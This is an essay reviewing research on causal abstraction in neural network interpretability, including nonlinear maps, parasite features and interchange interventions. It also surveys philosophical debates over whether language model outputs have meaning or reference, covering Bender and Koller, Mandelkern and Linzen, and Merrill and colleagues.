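In a standard test case, a network receives two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched. Two smiling faces and two black diamonds, for example, should get a "yes". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe how researchers tried to match a trained network to an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. The match failed when they used individual numbers in the activations as the variables, but succeeded once they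 rotated the activations. So the network had an internal variable for "the first two are the same", although no single number in it stood for that.

### What if the map does the work?

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, it can match almost any network to any algorithm for a task the network can do, so a match found this way is weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

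The proof relies on different texts normally producing different activations, which lets a flexible enough map φ treat each text separately. For each swap, φ can send the activation to a point from which the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. The proof assumes that every answer can be produced from some point at that layer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn a point into an answer.

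Training can find such maps even for the untrained language models mentioned earlier. In that task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm's only internal variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tried this on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage. Linear maps gave a nearly perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

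The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. In a small network trained on the four-object task, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer, as if the variables had become harder to access there. This difference between layers disappeared with a nonlinear map.

Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and more flexible maps the non-linear representation dilemma, because there is no agreed way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Even if we counted the bits needed to describe the map, as Voita and Titov did for probes, someone would still have to decide how many bits an extra point of accuracy is worth. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps tracked the model's actual ability more closely than nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

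A better reply is to test the map on new material. The nonlinear map failed when the test prompts used names that were not in the training prompts. A map that works only for names from its training prompts, such as Juana and Kristi, probably does not identify a variable for who gives something to whom.

Geiger and colleagues judge explanations mainly by how well they generalise. They accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which made the idea of "implementing a computation" trivial by defining it loosely. They keep the permissive definition because even an elaborate map gives real control over the network's answers, but they deny that every correct claim of this kind is a good explanation. If a child compares shapes and faces by judging each pair separately, we would expect the child to be able to compare arrows that point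 up or down too. An explanation that predicts this is more useful than one that only fits the cases already tested. They cite an experiment in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it changes what the test establishes.

### Swaps that succeed with unused features

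Even linear maps can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only two directions. One direction separates the inputs by some property and the other changes the output, but the model itself never connects the two.

Take a model that has read "The man next to the counter" or "The woman next to the counter". It should continue with "is" in both cases. Suppose its activation has two numbers, *g* for gender (−1 for the man, 1 for the woman) and *n* for grammatical number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural), and only *n* affects the verb. The activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Now describe them with the coordinates

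*u* = *g* and *v* = *n* − *g*

which give (−1, 0) for the man and (1, −2) for the woman. If we copy the woman's *u* into the man's activation, the coordinates become (1, 0). Converting back gives *g* = 1 and *n* = *v* + *g* = 1, which is plural, so the model writes "are". Someone who saw only the result of the swap might conclude that the model makes verbs plural after feminine nouns. But the model would have written "is" after either sentence.

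The researchers found such a feature in Pythia-1b. That example is harmless because nobody would believe in a rule that links gender to verb number. Their second example is more worrying because an interpretability benchmark had proposed the variable as plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 into the tens column, so swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded.

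Two checks counted against the idea that the model uses the map. First, removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Second, the researchers moved activations across the whole plane and recorded the model's answers. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular direction. By contrast, when the researchers tested whether a verb's subject was singular or plural, a feature the model does use, each sentence already lay in the part of the plane that produced the matching verb.

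In Harding's terms, the carry feature passes a swap test but fails the removal test for use. A failed removal test isn't conclusive either, since models can compensate for a missing part or store a concept in more than one direction, as BERT did with gender. The map of the plane therefore helps by showing whether the model's own activations already lie where they should if the supposed variable is real.

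Steering can show that a region of activation space influences the output without showing that the model uses that region when it reads ordinary text. For example, Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards the centre of a region, and the topic of the text changed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree under corresponding interventions, the agreement may not show where in the network each variable is.

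### When is a concept wrong?

Harding's third condition is easy to meet in an explicit algorithm. In the four-object task, suppose both faces are smiling and we set the variable for "the faces match" to 0. That variable is now wrong, and if the variable for the shapes is right, the answer will be wrong too.

A trained network is less clear-cut. Geiger and colleagues imagine one that follows the algorithm except for a single pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. To say that the network misrepresents that pair, as seems natural, we have to prefer this algorithm to a more complex one with the exception built in. The more complex algorithm would match the network exactly, and by that algorithm the network has made no mistake.

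They suggest doing so because a larger system may treat the network's answer as an error and correct it, or because the simpler algorithm may predict new behaviour better. The same choice arises if a model reliably recognises open doors except when it reads "La porte n'est pas fermée." It may have the concept of an open door and misapply it to that sentence, or it may have a slightly different concept and apply it correctly every time.

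## Is any of this meaning, or only structure among words?

An intervention can show that a model uses an internal state tracking whether a door is open. One can accept that result and still deny that the model's output "The door is open" is about a door. As Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, people assessing the same system often start from different views of what gives words meaning, and those views determine which evidence counts.

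Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate by two kinds of semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations among pieces of text, for instance that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns relations between words and things. Five positions have defenders:

| Position | Does a model have inferential semantics? | Do its words refer to things? |
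|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because the arrangement of its internal states mirrors the world |
| Reference through history | Yes | Yes, because its words come from people who used them to refer |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |

Søgaard doubts that language models learn only syntax. Models are too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to generalise. To make an inference from "car" to "vehicle" that it hasn't seen before, a model needs some knowledge of how the two concepts relate. Søgaard argues that structure and history both determine what words refer to, with structure the more natural basis for colour words and history for proper names.

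### Meaning as what a speaker intends

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form (the text itself) cannot learn meaning. They tie meaning to communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to get across, which text alone doesn't contain. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable that two people use to talk, and learns to imitate one of them. It may use the word "coconut" correctly, but it couldn't pick out a coconut, because it knows only which words go together.

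In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) base their argument on speakers' intentions rather than on a lack of contact with things. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false. So her intention settled which kind of bat she meant, even though her listeners had good reason to read it the other way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and a speaker's attitudes have to connect it to the conventions of one.

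For them, it is enough that the speaker has a concept corresponding to the word and that a thought containing this concept explains why the speaker said it, even without a conscious intention. They argue that language models fail even this test, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But the vector is the same only until attention brings in information from the earlier words. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play", which a transformer represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

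Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because developers train a model to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it has would be about tokens. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why the outputs are so useful if they are meaningless. They answer that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "a bat", readers take it to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true. Soatto and colleagues similarly claim that people attribute meaning from outside.

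On this view, none of the four accounts of a concept gives a meaning. A class of sentences and a continuation distribution both consist of more text. A direction or region could at most be a vehicle, if it served as the concept behind an intention. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard, an internal state would be relevant evidence if it distinguished the two kinds of bat and explained the model's choice of words across many phrasings. Experiments by Dumas and colleagues come fairly close to this for simple nouns, because averaged activations for a word led the model to translate it in one prompt and define it in another. A sceptic could still reply that the state is about words for books and not about books. Bender and Koller are harder to persuade with tests of text-only models, since they argue that learning meaning from text is impossible in principle.

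### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that reference is the basis of meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine can exist. "Postage stamp" has referents, but a stamp could be made of glass, too small to see or entirely online, and nobody has considered all the possibilities. Something is a stamp because of its role in paying for and delivering letters. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

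Piantadosi and Hill defend a version of conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. They conclude that researchers must examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to determine whether it has meanings, because its architecture, training data and objective can't settle the question. They think text can supply many of the right relations because people's concepts produced the text, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. On this view, the octopus lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, such as its appearance, but has others. People likewise had a meaning for "water" before anyone knew that it was H₂O.

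Critics doubt that relations among words are enough for meaning. On one version of the theory, a speaker means "and" by a word if the speaker infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic gate has the same structure if it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. In the gate, 1 may stand for a high voltage or a bright light. The pattern is about logic only if A and B already express propositions. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block, a leading defender of the theory, required conceptual roles to connect perception with action, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense.

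The relations among the eight door sentences don't determine which class of sentences is about open doors. If we swap "open" with "shut" and "ouverte" with "fermée" throughout, every equivalence and contradiction among them remains. Adding "People can walk through" breaks the symmetry, but then something has to determine what "walk" is about. A large enough network of relations may leave only one plausible match with the world, which is the idea behind reference through structure.

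As evidence for such matches, Søgaard notes that researchers have aligned the word vectors of different languages without a dictionary and have found simple linear maps between text and image representations. These results would be surprising if the vectors were arranged arbitrarily. But an image representation is still only a representation of the world, so Søgaard calls this "weak" referential semantics, as opposed to the "strong" kind, which connects words to the things themselves.

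Piantadosi and Hill would probably accept parts of all four accounts. A direction or region carries a meaning only through its relations to the others. A class of sentences that entail one another captures some of those relations, and a continuation distribution records their effects on text. Since they regard the matter as empirical, they should change their minds if the relations inside models turned out to differ greatly from those among human concepts, or not to affect what models write.

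### Meaning through the history of words

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Their pattern isn't about anything. But when a student called Luke texts the same sentence, his message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

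Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one sentence that mistakenly credited Peano with something Gödel did. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, yet his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a word's reference depends largely on its history in a community of speakers. This view is called externalism because what fixes the reference lies outside the speaker's mind.

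If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the octopus argument starts from an incomplete description of the training data. A model learns from strings of symbols that people have used to refer to things, and that history may be enough for the model's words to refer to things too. Mandelkern and Linzen compare the model with Izzy, an imaginary person who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learned language from a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano.

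Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer, because the model may not belong to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. Kripke required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain of use. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit intention is enough, as it is for young children, and leave open whether models have one. Millière and Buckner describe two ways around the requirement. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design replaces the intention, since its makers built it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference without any intention. Neither argument easily covers new names, such as those a model gives to parts of a picture it has just drawn with text characters.

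Søgaard objects that this account is too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model. But Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, not whether the model understands them. A very poor model could print a name that refers to Peano without understanding anything.

Externalists can't equate reference with anything the four accounts describe. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid called "water" looks and behaves like ours but is chemically different. Models trained on identical texts from the two planets could have the same activations and continuation distributions, but their word "water" would refer to different liquids. On this view, directions and regions at most carry meaning, and a word might refer without them. A class of sentences could match a meaning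 if the sentences were grouped by what the community's words refer to. The most relevant evidence is probably about a model's place in that community, such as whether it changes its use of "elm" when it learns that experts use the word differently.

### What a learner can get from statements of equality

A more limited question is whether text could reveal which expressions have the same meaning. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) states this question mathematically. It starts from Bender and Koller's concession that program code contains some clues to its own meaning. For example, programmers write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which state that two expressions have the same value.

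The value of an expression *e* in a context κ is its denotation, written ⟦*e* | κ⟧. Merrill and colleagues give a learner an "assertion oracle", which correctly answers any question about whether two expressions have the same denotation in a given context. After finitely many questions, the learner must produce a representation μ(*e*) of each expression. A second program, δ, then receives two representations and a context but can't consult the oracle. The learner has emulated the language if δ is always right:

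⟦*e* | κ⟧ = ⟦*e′* | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(*e*), μ(*e′*) | κ) answers "yes"

This is always possible for a strongly transparent language, in which an expression has the same denotation wherever it can occur. Arithmetic without variables is an example. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at "8" and stores that string's position in the list. For "3+5" it also stops at "8", so δ only has to check whether the two positions are the same. The search always ends, at the latest when it reaches the original expression.

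The learner has found the equivalence classes and represented each by the position of its first member, but it has not learned what the expressions denote. If every denotation changed places with another, the oracle would give the same answers and the learner would store the same positions. A learner can therefore achieve emulation in this sense even if its representations don't refer to anything.

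Emulation can fail when denotations vary with context. Merrill and colleagues use short programs that define a function, leq(), which is True when *n* is less than *M*. Each program states its own *n*. *M* is fixed for the whole language, but the learner doesn't know whether it is a whole number or infinity. Suppose the learner asks whether leq() equals True for *n* = 3, 10 and 500, and each answer is "yes". *M* could be 501 or infinite. The learner stores the same representations in both cases, so δ must give the same result for *n* = 501, even though leq() is False there if *M* is 501 and True if *M* is infinite. The same problem arises with any finite list of questions.

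A learner that knows *M* can emulate the language even though leq() still varies with context, so context dependence alone does not cause the failure. The proof also requires the learner to answer perfectly for every *n*, however large. If *n* can't exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough. Someone who could run the programs but not look up *M* would also fail after finitely many runs, so the theorem is at least as much about finite evidence as about text. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar limit there.

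### Tests on small models

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested the idea on a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They trained two models of about 87 million parameters on statements that one formula equals another. One was built like GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and the other like RoBERTa, which predicts hidden tokens. The researchers then changed the language so that "not T" in one part of a formula could reverse the meaning of T in another. The table gives accuracy on new formulas, where guessing would score 50%.

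| Model and test | Fixed meanings | Context-dependent meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, probe for equality | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2 design, model's own prediction of the value | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa design, probe for equality | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa design, model's own prediction of the value | 95.4% | 50.4% |

The training text never stated directly that a formula equals T or F, yet both models learned to evaluate formulas with fixed meanings. This counts against Bender and Koller's claim that completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond any pure language model. The results depended heavily on the format of the training text. When it contained only statements of the form *a* = *b*, the probe on the GPT-2 design scored 50.5%. Adding *a* = *a* and *b* = *b* raised this to 92.7%, and also adding *b* = *a* raised it to 98.8%. These additions illustrate two of the three conditions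 for an equivalence relation.

Wu and colleagues then tested the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT on English. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" may not be, because she may not know that they are the same person. The researchers put both kinds of clause in every sentence so that a probe couldn't rely on the verb alone. Probes for whether two such sentences were equivalent scored 50.4% on GPT-2 and 51.0% on BERT.

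That result is weak evidence that the models lacked the distinction. In the logic experiment, the probe on the RoBERTa design also scored about 50% for fixed meanings, although the model evaluated 95.4% of the formulas correctly. The models were also small by current standards, with 1.5 billion and 340 million parameters.

Later work makes context dependence look less like a barrier. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment on a transformer trained to follow chains of variable assignments in simple programs, where a variable's value depends on the lines before it. Interventions showed that the model had learned a general method for tracking the chains, whatever the names and values. Millière and Buckner also report that leading models match or exceed people on programming benchmarks. These results show that transformers can handle expressions whose values change with context, though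 they don't cover sentences about what someone wants or believes.

### Images and human feedback

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained on text alone. A model that also learns from pictures has some of the perceptual information that the octopus lacked. Piantadosi and Hill think this information enriches concepts that already had some meaning, and they report that models trained on several kinds of data match human judgements better than text-only models do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably be less impressed, because a model encodes pictures as vectors too, and they hold that any set of vectors allows many interpretations.

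On the theories of representation that Millière and Buckner favour, a state represents something only if its function is to track that thing, and it can acquire this function through a history of selection. Training a model to predict the next token selects for states that help predict text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on human preferences can also select for states that help the model describe the world accurately. If so, a text-only model could represent the world, while a model trained on images might not if nothing had selected its states for accuracy. The argument depends on what the human judges reward, because if they mostly prefer a confident tone, training selects for that instead of accuracy.

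Schüle doubts that this kind of training changes much, because it mainly controls the output, and earlier models had similar abilities without it. Søgaard raises a more basic objection. Suppose a pretrained model already performs so well that feedback changes none of its weights. The chatbot and the original are then identical, but if feedback is what makes words refer, only the chatbot's words do, and the same would be true of copies of the two files. Søgaard finds this absurd. An externalist can answer that the ants' pattern and Luke's message also look identical, and one of them refers only because of its history.

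People who tie content to function would say that directions and regions can have content about the world. A state would have to meet Harding's conditions of information and use, and have been selected by training for tracking something in the world. Common misconceptions could provide a test, because predicting text favours the popular false answer over the true one. Researchers could look for internal states that distinguish the two answers, and intervene on them before and after training on human feedback to find out which ones the model's answers depend on.
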